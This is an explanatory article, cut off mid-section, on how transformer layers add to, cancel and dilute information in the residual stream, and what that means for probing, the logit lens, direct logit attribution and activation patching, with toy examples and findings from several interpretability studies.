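# Overwritten and Contradictory Information in the Transformer Residual Stream, and the Reliability of Activation Patching

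## What the residual stream is, and what probing and patching do

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current large language models, takes a text split into pieces called tokens and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds something to that vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It contains whatever the layers have computed so far, which can include facts about the situation in the text, such as where a chess piece stands or which box holds the key.

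Layers only add to the residual stream, so an old fact stays there when a new one arrives, unless a later layer cancels it. The vectors for different words can also carry different versions of the same fact. Probing and activation patching are two of the main methods of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a property off the vectors, while activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Either method can give misleading results when the stream holds cancelled, outdated or conflicting information.

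### From text to prediction

The pieces of text, called tokens, are whole words or fragments of words. The model first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table called the embedding. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google whose vectors have 2,560 entries and pass through 34 layers. Recording every token's vector after every layer produces a grid, with tokens across and layers up. Each cell, which is one layer at one token position, is called a site.

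Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a weight for every position it can read, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the vector at *i*. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which established the residual-stream view, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, because different matrices determine each. A head can therefore attend to the right token and still copy only part of the information there.

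The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix and applies a non-linear function to get the activations of its neurons. Each neuron has a fixed vector, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activation, and the sum of these scaled vectors is added to the stream.

Write $x_i^l$ for the stream at position *i* after layer *l*. The update rule, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in two steps, is then

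$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}})$$

where $x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. (In some models, such as GPT-J, attention and MLP run in parallel, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes, but both still add.) Each vector that a component adds is a write. Apply the rule layer after layer and the final vector turns out to be the embedding plus every write at that position.

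After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The model normalises a copy of the stream vector before each component reads it, and again before the unembedding. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply a learned scaling. Because of the division, how strongly a component reads any one write depends on the size of everything else in the stream.

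### Adding without replacing

Language models of this type use causal masking, so a head at position *i* can read only positions up to and including *i*. Later tokens therefore cannot change the vectors at earlier positions. For example, in the text "The key is in the red box. Sam moves it to the blue box," the vectors at "red box" are the same whether or not the second sentence follows. Any correction has to be stored at later positions, and the outdated value remains at the earlier ones, where later heads can still read it.

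Later layers can do more at a single position, but they too can only add to the residual stream. People who say a layer "overwrote" something may mean that it added a vector opposing the earlier one, that it added larger vectors that make the earlier one relatively small, or that later components stopped reading the earlier vector, which is still intact.

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Its stream has three entries and its vocabulary has two words, *red* and *blue*. The first entry is the logit for *red*, the second is the logit for *blue*, and the third holds something unrelated. We ignore normalisation for now. The embedding is (0, 0, 1). Layer 1 writes (4, 0, 0), so the stream becomes (4, 0, 1). Layer 2 partly erases what layer 1 wrote by reading the first two entries and adding −0.75 times each, here (−3, 0, 0), which leaves (1, 0, 1).

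A trained model might do this because room in the stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and that information written to the stream stays there until a layer actively deletes it. They saw hints of "memory management" in neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and in heads that attend mostly to their own position and write back something like the negative of what they read. These were observations about weights. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) later studied this kind of deletion in a small four-layer model.

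A later write can bury an earlier one through normalisation, without cancelling it. Suppose layer 2 instead adds (0, 0, 12), so that the stream is (4, 0, 13). The first entry is still 4, but after division by the root mean square, the logit for *red* falls from 1.68 before layer 2 to 0.51. Every component downstream now reads the earlier write at less than a third of its former strength.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why edits to the stream do not simply add up, even though layers write to it by addition. If an experimenter adds a vector *v* to the stream at some layer, all later layers recompute their writes from the changed input, and they do so non-linearly. The final stream is therefore not the old final stream plus *v*.

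Some recent models also depart from the plain rule. Those in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widen the residual stream into several parallel streams and mix them between layers, using a learned matrix whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each sum to one. Mixing can therefore weaken a write in the stream where it began without any component opposing it, although the total across the streams stays the same. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an open 781-million-parameter model of this design. In *Ablate and Rescue*, they observe that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

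### Reading the stream

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts with known labels ("the key is in the red box", "the key is in the blue box"), saves the activations at one site, and trains a classifier to predict the label from them. The researcher then tests the classifier on texts held out from training. The classifier is usually linear, which means it separates the labels along a direction in activation space.

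High accuracy shows that the information is there in a form the classifier can use, but not how strong the write is. In the toy model, a text about a blue box would leave (0, 1, 1) after layer 2, where the red one leaves (1, 0, 1). A linear probe separates those two perfectly, even though layer 2 has erased three quarters of the original write. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but this is no evidence that the pond represents the word. The probe may also learn the task by itself. Ferrando and colleagues describe a check for this, which is to train the probe on randomised labels and see how well it does.

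The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. In the toy model it gives *red* a probability of 98 per cent after layer 1 and 73 per cent after layer 2. The architecture does not guarantee that a middle layer encodes information in the same way as the last one, so the method should be trusted only as far as its results support it.

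The logit lens sometimes misses information that is present in the vector. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the token for the city, the logit lens ranked the state among its top five words only from layer 22 (the median over 25 questions). A second lens, the Jacobian lens, found the state in the same vectors from layer 7. It first corrects each vector using an estimate, averaged over many texts, of how a small change at that layer alters the output. A researcher with only the logit lens would have placed the state's first appearance fifteen layers too late.

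Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to a single write instead of the whole stream. For a component *c* that writes the vector $f^c$, its contribution to the logit of token *w* is

$$f^c \cdot W_U[w]$$

where $W_U[w]$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for *w*. In the toy model layer 1 gets +4 for *red* and layer 2 gets −3. The sum, +1, is correct. Still, anyone who looked at layer 1 alone would credit it with an effect four times larger than what survives.

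Normalisation also introduces error into direct logit attribution. A component's true direct effect is the change in the logits when one subtracts its write from the final stream and normalises the result again, but direct logit attribution reuses the old normalisation factor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the attribution was off by 49 per cent of the size of the true direct effect. They then fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, and the error fell to zero. Even an exact figure for the direct effect would leave out the write's effects through later components that read it.

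### Replacing part of the stream

Lenses and probes don't change the model, but finding out what information it uses requires changing something. The crudest method is ablation, which removes a component's information by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros, like added noise, can produce activations unlike those the model normally has, in which case the resulting damage is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

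Activation patching is more targeted. It uses two prompts that align token by token but differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, the donor, and saves the activation at a chosen site. They then run the model on the other prompt, the recipient, and replace the activation at the same site with the saved one. The model computes everything downstream from the replacement. The site may be the whole residual stream at one position or something narrower, such as the output of a single attention head.

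The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so only differences between logits have absolute meaning. A patch's effect is the logit difference with the patch minus the logit difference without it. The conclusions that an effect supports depend partly on whether the clean prompt is the donor (denoising) or the recipient (noising).

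Here is a patch in the toy model, again with invented numbers. The recipient text mentions a red box and the donor text a blue one.

| | Recipient run | Donor run | Recipient run, patched after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Layer 1 adds | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Stream after layer 1 | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1), copied from donor |
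| Layer 2 adds | (−3, 0, 0) | (0, −3, 0) | (0, −3, 0) |
| Final stream | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Logit difference, *red* minus *blue* | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The patch changes the logit difference by −2. Direct logit attribution would have implied a change of −8, because it scores layer 1's write at +4 in one run and −4 in the other. The actual change is smaller because layer 2 reads the patched value and cancels three quarters of it too. If the experimenter had frozen layer 2's old write, the final stream would have been (−3, 4, 1), which neither text produces.

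The toy patch had to succeed, however, because with only one position, copying the whole stream copies everything the rest of the model uses. In a real model the other positions still hold the recipient's information, so the place where a patch works is somewhat informative. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a list of countries and capitals ending in "Russia", and copied in the vector at that token from a matching prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21 the copy changed the answer from *Moscow* to *Tokyo*, but from layer 22 on it had no effect. By then the later positions already held the information needed for the answer, so the rest of the computation no longer depended on the country's own token.

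### Where the stream can disagree with itself

With these tools, we can define "inconsistent" for a residual stream. The word covers different situations, which require different evidence.

The residual stream at a single position can carry different information at different layers. On the Dallas question, the Jacobian lens's top word at the final token was *Illinois* at layer 23, *Texas* at layer 25, *Dallas* from layer 26 to 30 and *Austin* from layer 31. A contradiction requires two different values for the same variable, as when the stream gives the key's location as the red box at one layer and the blue box at a later one. Most of the Dallas readings don't conflict in this way. For example, *Texas* is the state, an intermediate step toward its capital, *Austin*.

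Two positions can also hold conflicting information at the same layer. In the Russia experiment, after a copy at layer 22 or above, the country token holds Japan while the final token still leads to *Moscow*, and the model answers *Moscow*. Ordinary text can create the same kind of conflict when a later sentence changes a fact already stored at an earlier token. The model's answer then depends on which positions later heads read.

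Finally, what the stream represents can differ from what the model outputs. In the Dallas question, *Texas* is readable at both the city token and the final token. Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens's directions to swap the state for another one at each token separately. Swapping at the city token produced the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs. Swapping at the final token did so in at most 8 per cent, and on the Dallas question itself the model named the new state, *California*, instead of its capital, *Sacramento*. A lens shows the same word at both tokens, but the model uses only the representation at the city token to get from the state to its capital.

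A looser mismatch appears when the model reasons in writing. Among simple factual questions that Gemma answered correctly step by step, the logit lens ranked the final answer first at some site before the first word of reasoning in 89 per cent of cases. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the figure was 7 per cent. So on most of the factual questions, the answer could be read from the stream before the model wrote the steps that appear to find it. The experiment did not edit this early answer, so it is unclear whether the written steps depend on it.

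## How later layers remove or oppose what earlier layers wrote

Erasure takes three steps. A component writes a vector to the residual stream, later components read it and use it, and then some component reads it and adds roughly its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* defines erasure this way and measures it with the projection ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^{2}}$$

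where *b* is the original write and *a* is the vector to compare with it. If *a* is the stream at some later point, the ratio gives the fraction of *b* still present: 1 means all of it and 0 means none. If *a* is another component's write, a negative ratio means that this component opposes *b*.

In the toy model from the previous section, layer 1 wrote (4, 0, 0) and layer 2 wrote (−3, 0, 0). The ratio of the second write to the first is −12/16, or −0.75, and that of the final stream (1, 0, 1) to the first write is 4/16, or 0.25. Ratios add as writes do, so one can calculate each component's share of the removal.

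The measure does not show whether a component that writes in the opposite direction has read *b* or does so by coincidence. It also leaves out the effect of normalisation. In the version of the toy model where layer 2 writes (0, 0, 12), the ratio stays at 1, although normalisation cuts the first write's effect on the logit by more than two thirds.

### Six heads that remove one head's output

The study looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer GPT-2-style model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. The clearest case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). On 300 random samples of training text, the ratio of the stream to L0H2's output rose to about 1 when the head wrote to the stream, stayed there through the end of layer 1, and fell almost to 0 during layer 2's attention step.

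Six of the eight heads in layer 2 opposed what L0H2 wrote. The median ratio of their combined output to L0H2's was −0.907, so they typically removed about 91 per cent of it. The middle half of the cases ran from −0.70 to −1.13, so in at least a quarter of all cases the six heads subtracted more than L0H2 had written.

Opposite directions alone don't prove that one component responds to another. The researchers therefore subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the six heads copy from, and left the heads' attention patterns unchanged. With this path cut, 0.91 of L0H2's output remained after layer 2's attention, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. So the removal depends on the heads reading L0H2's output. In the cut run, the fraction remaining fell further after layer 2, which suggests that later components take over some of the removal, an instance of self-repair.

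The middle step of the definition has less support. The experiments show that L0H2 writes to the residual stream and that later components remove its output, but they don't identify which components use that output in between, so the head's function remains unclear.

### What erasure does to direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores a write as if it reached the output intact. For L0H2 that assumption fails. On 30 random training samples, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* took the model's top two predictions at every position and computed how much L0H2 contributed to the logit difference between them. It did the same for the part of the six heads' output that depends on reading L0H2. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61. On average, the erasing heads took back about 61 per cent of what the attribution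 credited to L0H2. (The figure of 91 per cent above is about the whole vector, while this one covers only the direction that separates two tokens.)

The researchers then built four prompts to show how misleading this can be. They picked tokens whose unembedding directions align with L0H2's output and, for each token, wrote a prompt that makes it the natural next word.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
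|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class whose first method starts with "def" | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

On each prompt, direct logit attribution gives L0H2 a sizeable share of the credit. If the head's contribution to "bottom" depended on the sentence about the cupboard, replacing its input with an unrelated text should remove that contribution. The researchers tried 300 unrelated texts, and the head's attribution for "bottom" hardly changed. They ran the same test on the four other heads with the highest attribution on each prompt, and those scores changed sharply.

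L0H2 therefore adds nearly the same push regardless of the text, and layer 2 removes most of it. The study recommends averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push cancels, and checking the result with activation patching. Because the four tokens were chosen to make the method fail, they show how large its errors can be but not how often they occur.

### Opposition between layers in larger models

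The GELU-4L study covers only one head in a tiny model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for layers that oppose each other in seven families of open models, and did most of their detailed work on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared everything a layer adds at a token with what each other layer adds, using cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which runs from −1 to 1). They averaged the results over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

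In five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to partly oppose the output of the layer just before it. The similarity between the two averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. Outputs from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern, possibly because they use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

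If two writes have the same length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Such a value is very unlikely to arise by chance, since even a similarity below −0.1 between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is about as rare as a six-sigma event. But a layer's outputs are not random directions, so this comparison exaggerates how unusual the similarity is. Patrawala and colleagues used a stricter baseline, drawn at random from each layer's actual outputs, and still put a typical case at about three sigma.

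The pattern comes from training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 per cent of pretraining and visible by 21 per cent, and it then grew stronger. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. This is the same kind of evidence that cutting the path in GELU-4L gave, but for whole layers.

The timing differs, however, because L0H2's output passed through layer 1 untouched before layer 2 removed it. Such a delay would be expected if layers erase only to free up space, since it gives several components time to use the information, whereas removal by the very next layer leaves it available to only one. Patrawala and colleagues suggest "propose-and-reject", in which a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. Opposition was most frequent on tokens whose meaning depends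 heavily on the surrounding text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline had an average of 12.4 opposing pairs of adjacent layers, and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. This pattern fits their account, though it doesn't show that any particular removed feature was a rejected candidate.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the similarity between each layer's write and the whole residual stream it is added to, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The similarity was mostly positive near the start, then largely negative for the rest of the first half, which they interpret as erasing. Around the middle it became positive again, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream. They caution that models probably store overlapping features, which makes this interpretation less certain, and that the measure misses new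 features a layer writes while it erases old ones. A negative similarity with the whole stream also doesn't show which earlier write the layer opposes.

Opposition between layers also occurs in models with billions of parameters, but the evidence there is statistical. Unlike the GELU-4L study, neither study traces a particular write to the components that remove it.

### Lowering a prediction

Some components oppose a prediction rather than any one component's write. For example, in the text "All's fair in love and", heads that copy earlier words will raise the logit of "love", and something has to lower it for "war" to be the top prediction.

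In GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) mainly suppresses tokens that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the context. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing call this copy suppression in *All's Fair in Love and Love*. The head attends back to the token's earlier occurrence and writes a vector that lowers the token's logit. This mechanism explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model. The full paper, *Copy Suppression* (2023), also found the behaviour in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in some Pythia models.

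The head makes the model's probabilities more accurate overall, because naive copying is often wrong. Several earlier studies of narrow tasks had found "negative heads" that consistently favoured the wrong answer. *Copy Suppression* explains them by the same mechanism, in which the head lowers the probability of a word from the context even when that word is the right answer.

The six heads in GELU-4L respond to the output of one head, whereas L10H7 responds to a prediction, whichever components produced it. Direct logit attribution is misleading here too, because neither L10H7's score nor the score of a head that copies "love" gives the net effect of copying. The scores also depend on each other, because once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit, a second suppressing head in layer 11 has less to suppress. If an experimenter ablates L10H7, the second head suppresses more.

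Suppression neurons in late MLP layers have a similar effect. They lower the logits of a group of tokens, while prediction neurons raise them. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) automatically classified neurons in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that suppression neurons outnumbered prediction neurons in the last layers. They propose that the model ends with a stage of "residual sharpening", where it removes features that are no longer needed and would add noise to the prediction.

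They present this as a hypothesis, and counting neurons by their effect on the vocabulary doesn't show which features those neurons remove from the stream. The hypothesis is compatible with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B strengthens the stream. Both could be true even in the same model, because a layer's total write can point along the stream while lowering the logits of particular tokens.

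### Dilution as the stream grows

The buried write in the toy model lost influence although nothing opposed it. In a real model, this happens gradually as the stream grows. Every layer normalises its input, so at the start of training all attention and MLP steps write vectors of about the same expected length. The stream is the sum of these vectors, so it keeps getting longer. If the writes all had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, the stream after *n* writes would be √*n* times as long as a single write. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with two writes each, so any one write would end up at about 8 per cent of the stream's length.

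Training could make up for this by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay, which penalizes large weights, works against that. In the trained Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows quickly and the writes grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, the writes stay fairly steady in size through the first half of the network, drop sharply around the middle and rise again in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues likewise found that MLP outputs have the largest norms near the end in all eleven models they measured.

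Because the stream vector grows longer with depth, a typical late write also changes its direction less. The last few layers are the exception, and they also contain the suppression neurons. Judging whether a late layer can still read an early write requires comparing the write's length with the whole stream's, as well as computing the write's projection ratio.

### When the context contradicts a memorised answer

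A text in the prompt can contradict what a model has memorised, for example by saying that the capital of France is London, not Paris. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions about such facts from the text or from memory, depending on an instruction in the prompt. They then patched attention outputs at the last token from one prompt into another. They tracked the competing answers through the layers with a decoding method similar in purpose to the logit lens.

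Minder and colleagues search for the important layers in two steps. They first find a run of layers where patching makes the donor's answer readable in the recipient's stream. If the answer fades in later layers, they patch more layers until it persists to the output. They call these additional layers inhibition layers because, without the patch, those layers suppress the donor's answer.

Later attention layers can thus oppose an answer already in the residual stream. But the experiment itself partly creates this conflict, because the later heads still read the recipient's prompt at all the other positions, and that prompt supports a different answer.

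In an ordinary run, the model may avoid the conflict. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from answering from the text to answering from memory, or the reverse. But when switching to the text, the probability of the text's answer stayed low until after layer 24, and no patch that excluded layer 24 transferred either answer. Most likely, layers 12 to 16 encode which source to use, and layer 24 then loads the answer from that source. If so, the losing answer may never reach the last token in readable form, and later layers would have nothing to erase there.

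A further test supports this. The researchers found a single direction at layer 16 that encodes the choice of source, deleted the instruction from the prompt, and set the stream's value along that direction by hand. The model then gave the right answer under both settings for 83 per cent of questions, compared with 95 per cent when it had the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the model before fine-tuning, for 73 per cent of questions.

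### Clearing a vector exactly

The erasure in GELU-4L is approximate, but Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer layer can clear a vector completely under some assumptions. They study looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Anything left over from one pass could corrupt the next, so their constructions need a way to reset the stream.

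Suppose certain coordinates of the stream contain a vector φ of length 1. An MLP reads only those coordinates and normalises them, which leaves φ unchanged up to a known factor. It then computes −φ using two neurons per coordinate, since

$$-x=\max(0,-x)-\max(0,x)$$

and writes the result to the same coordinates. The sum is φ − φ = 0. If the layer writes a new vector there at the same time, it has overwritten the old one.

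Normalisation discards length, so a layer that reads a vector of unknown length can recover its direction but not how much to subtract. Merrill and Sabharwal get around this with a second construction. If a layer computes a vector δ from the stream and writes it to blank coordinates, the values it used to compute δ remain in the stream. The next layer can repeat the computation with the signs flipped and write −δ to cancel δ.

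Both constructions rely on a learned mask that lets each layer read only the coordinates it needs. Standard transformers lack such a mask, and their features probably overlap, so removing one write exactly would tend to disturb others. The proof shows that exact removal is arithmetically possible, but not that training produces it. GELU-4L's heads also read a vector and write its negative, but the amount they write varies widely around the amount that would cancel the vector exactly.

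### Whether leftovers matter

A write may also stay in the stream after it is no longer needed. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) tested whether such leftovers affect the answer by removing them. They trained 40 small transformers to sort lists of integers, each with two layers and one attention head per layer. Seventeen of them needed both attention layers. In these models, the final stream is the sum of five vectors: the embedding, the two attention outputs and the two MLP outputs.

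The researchers removed the first attention output as soon as the first MLP had read it, so that no later component could use it. In all 17 models, the top prediction stayed the same for at least 98.5 per cent of positions. Next they left that output in place and removed the first MLP's output from the final stream only, after the second layer had read it. The top prediction stayed the same at least 91 per cent of the time in 12 models, but only 2 to 47 per cent of the time in the other five.

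In these models, then, the first attention output stays in the stream to the end but has almost no influence on the top prediction beyond what the first MLP takes from it. A probe might still read it there, and direct logit attribution would still give it a score. (Probabilities could shift without changing the top prediction, so the test is a lenient one.)

The five failures show that a write may still matter after a later layer has used it. Gatmiry and colleagues trained all these models on the same task with the same architecture. Four of the failures had the largest vocabulary and one had the second largest, but other models with those vocabularies passed. Whether the final readout needs an old write can therefore depend on the random starting weights, so researchers have to test each model separately.

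### Giving layers a separate memory

In a standard transformer, one vector serves as both scratch space and answer. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, separated the two roles in a design called Ledger Residuals. Each token has a scratch stream *D*, which layers can erase, and a protected stream *C*, which they can only add to. After each attention or MLP step with output $y_\ell$, the streams update as

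$$D_\ell = D_{\ell-1} - \beta^{e}_\ell \odot (k_\ell^\top D_{\ell-1})\,k_\ell + \beta^{w}_\ell \odot g(y_\ell)$$

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell)$$

The middle term of the first line explicitly erases the part of *D* that lies along a learned direction $k_\ell$, whichever component put it there. The gate $\beta^{e}_\ell$ controls how much to erase, the gate $\beta^{w}_\ell$ controls how much new content goes in, and $c_\ell$ controls how much of the scratch stream to add to *C*. The maps *g* and *P* are learned. By the end of training, the unembedding reads only *C*.

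Vemula tested whether transformers develop massive activations, a few entries of the stream that are far larger than the rest and sit mostly at the first token, as a makeshift way to keep something stable in a stream that layers keep changing. If so, a protected stream should make them unnecessary, but in a model with 290 million parameters, the protected stream developed the same kind of outlier. It was smaller than in a standard transformer (7 times the median entry, against 28) but more concentrated on the first token. Penalising additions to *C* only made the outlier more persistent.

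The separation did not measurably improve text prediction either. All versions performed about equally well, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) between 55.4 and 57.7. The models were small and each version was trained only once, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also measured outliers rather than erasure, so it does not show whether an explicit eraser leaves less leftover information.

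González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, kept the ordinary stream and added a second memory beside it, a matrix *M* for each token. In the simplest version, each layer stores its output *v* under a key *k* by adding the product $vk^\top$ to the matrix. A later layer with the query *q* then receives the stream plus

$$Mq=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$$

which is a sum of all earlier writes, weighted by how well each key matches the query. A layer can therefore retrieve an earlier write, at least approximately, even if another layer has since cancelled it in the stream. The main version fits the matrix so that it reproduces the stored outputs as closely as possible, and it has learned forgetting factors that can discount older ones.

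This did improve prediction. Perplexity fell from 12.73 to 12.08 in a model with 400 million parameters and from 9.48 to 9.15 in one with 1.5 billion. Shorter training runs of the smaller model indicate where the gain comes from:

| Version | Perplexity relative to the main version |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer, no memory | +0.78 |
| Simplest memory, which only adds | +0.07 |
| No forgetting factors | −0.01 |
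| Layers read the memory but not the stream | +1.88 |
| Each layer's output replaces the stream | +0.87 |

The memory that only adds kept about nine tenths of the improvement, and switching off forgetting did not hurt performance. The models gained mainly from retrieving particular earlier writes, and hardly at all from discarding old ones. Both versions that interrupted the ordinary stream did worse than a standard transformer, so the models still needed it.

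## What happens to an old value when the text changes a fact

In this short text, modeled on the prompts that researchers use, a watch replaces a jar in Box 2: "The jar is in Box 2. The peach is in Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Put the watch into Box 2. Box 2 contains the". The next word should be "watch". Causal masking prevents the removal from changing the vectors in the first sentence, which still link the jar to Box 2. That link is now a stale value, meaning one that later text has replaced but a probe can still read.

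| Part of the text | What its vectors hold when the question comes |
|---|---|
| "The jar is in Box 2." | The jar's link to Box 2, now stale |
| "Remove the jar from Box 2." | The jar again, with information that it has gone |
| "Put the watch into Box 2." | The watch's link to Box 2, now current |
| "Box 2 contains the" | The box in question and, in later layers, the answer |

A model could handle this in two ways. It could work out the contents of every box after each sentence and store them at the newest token, so that the final "the" only has to look up the latest version. The old value would then hardly matter, because no later step has to read it. Or the model could keep the sentences separate and combine them once the question names a box, in which case the jar and the watch would compete as answers to any question about Box 2.

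### Binding and lookback

Either way, the model has to store which object belongs to which box, which researchers call binding. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) studies binding mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which encodes whether it came first or second. It copies the IDs of the character and the object to the token for their drink, where they act as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the last token receives copies of their IDs, which act as a pointer. In the binding lookback, attention heads match the pointer to the address and retrieve the drink's own ordering ID. In the answer lookback, the last token uses that ID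 as a new pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

For many layers, then, the last token holds something like "the second drink" and not yet "coffee". Prakash and colleagues showed this by patching. Their donor story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied the last token's vector after layer 56, the model output "tea", because the vector already contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but beer is the first drink in the recipient story, so a copied pointer to "the first drink" would produce it.

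Models also use other kinds of pointer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". With 20 pairs in a list, the pointer to a position worked well at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the models relied more on a lexical mechanism, which retrieves the item paired with the word in the question, and a reflexive one, which points directly at the answer word.

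None of these lists or stories replaces a fact. In the box example, a lexical search for the contents of Box 2 would match both the jar and the watch, and an ordering ID shows when an object was mentioned but not whether it is still in the box. Binding alone is therefore not enough for the model to choose between them.

### Combining the sentences at the question

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for a running record in texts with seven boxes and a series of operations that put, remove or move objects. They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the final "the". For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicted which box held the object, or that none did, while a local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box in question. Most objects don't appear in a given text, so a probe could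 score well by always predicting "absent". The researchers therefore also scored the probes on just the objects that the text mentions.

On those objects, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). A third set of probes could detect whether the text mentioned an object. So some information about the other boxes' objects reaches the last token, but it is mostly not sorted by box. The researchers also tried the other tokens of the question and the full stop before it, where the record might have been, but "the" gave the best results.

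Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel. If the last token instead worked through the operations in order, layer by layer, a probe for the contents of Box 2 before the removal should do best at an earlier layer than a probe for the final contents, but they found no such order.

A more powerful probe can recover current values by tracking changes itself, so its accuracy does not show that the model tracks them. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to read every object's location after every sentence of simple stories, using activations from the middle of Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe got 42.0 per cent right. A decoder that tracked people and their belongings from sentence to sentence, and applied the rule that an object moves with its holder, got 98.1 per cent. The same decoder got 98.5 per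 cent from the input embeddings of each sentence, before the model had computed anything, so it did not need the model's computation to track the locations.

### A tag that removes an object everywhere

To see how single operations work, Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads that bring a newly added object, such as the watch, into the answer. The model retrieves the object with a lookback much like the one it uses for objects in the opening description. It uses mostly different heads to bind added objects to their boxes, but many of the same heads to retrieve them.

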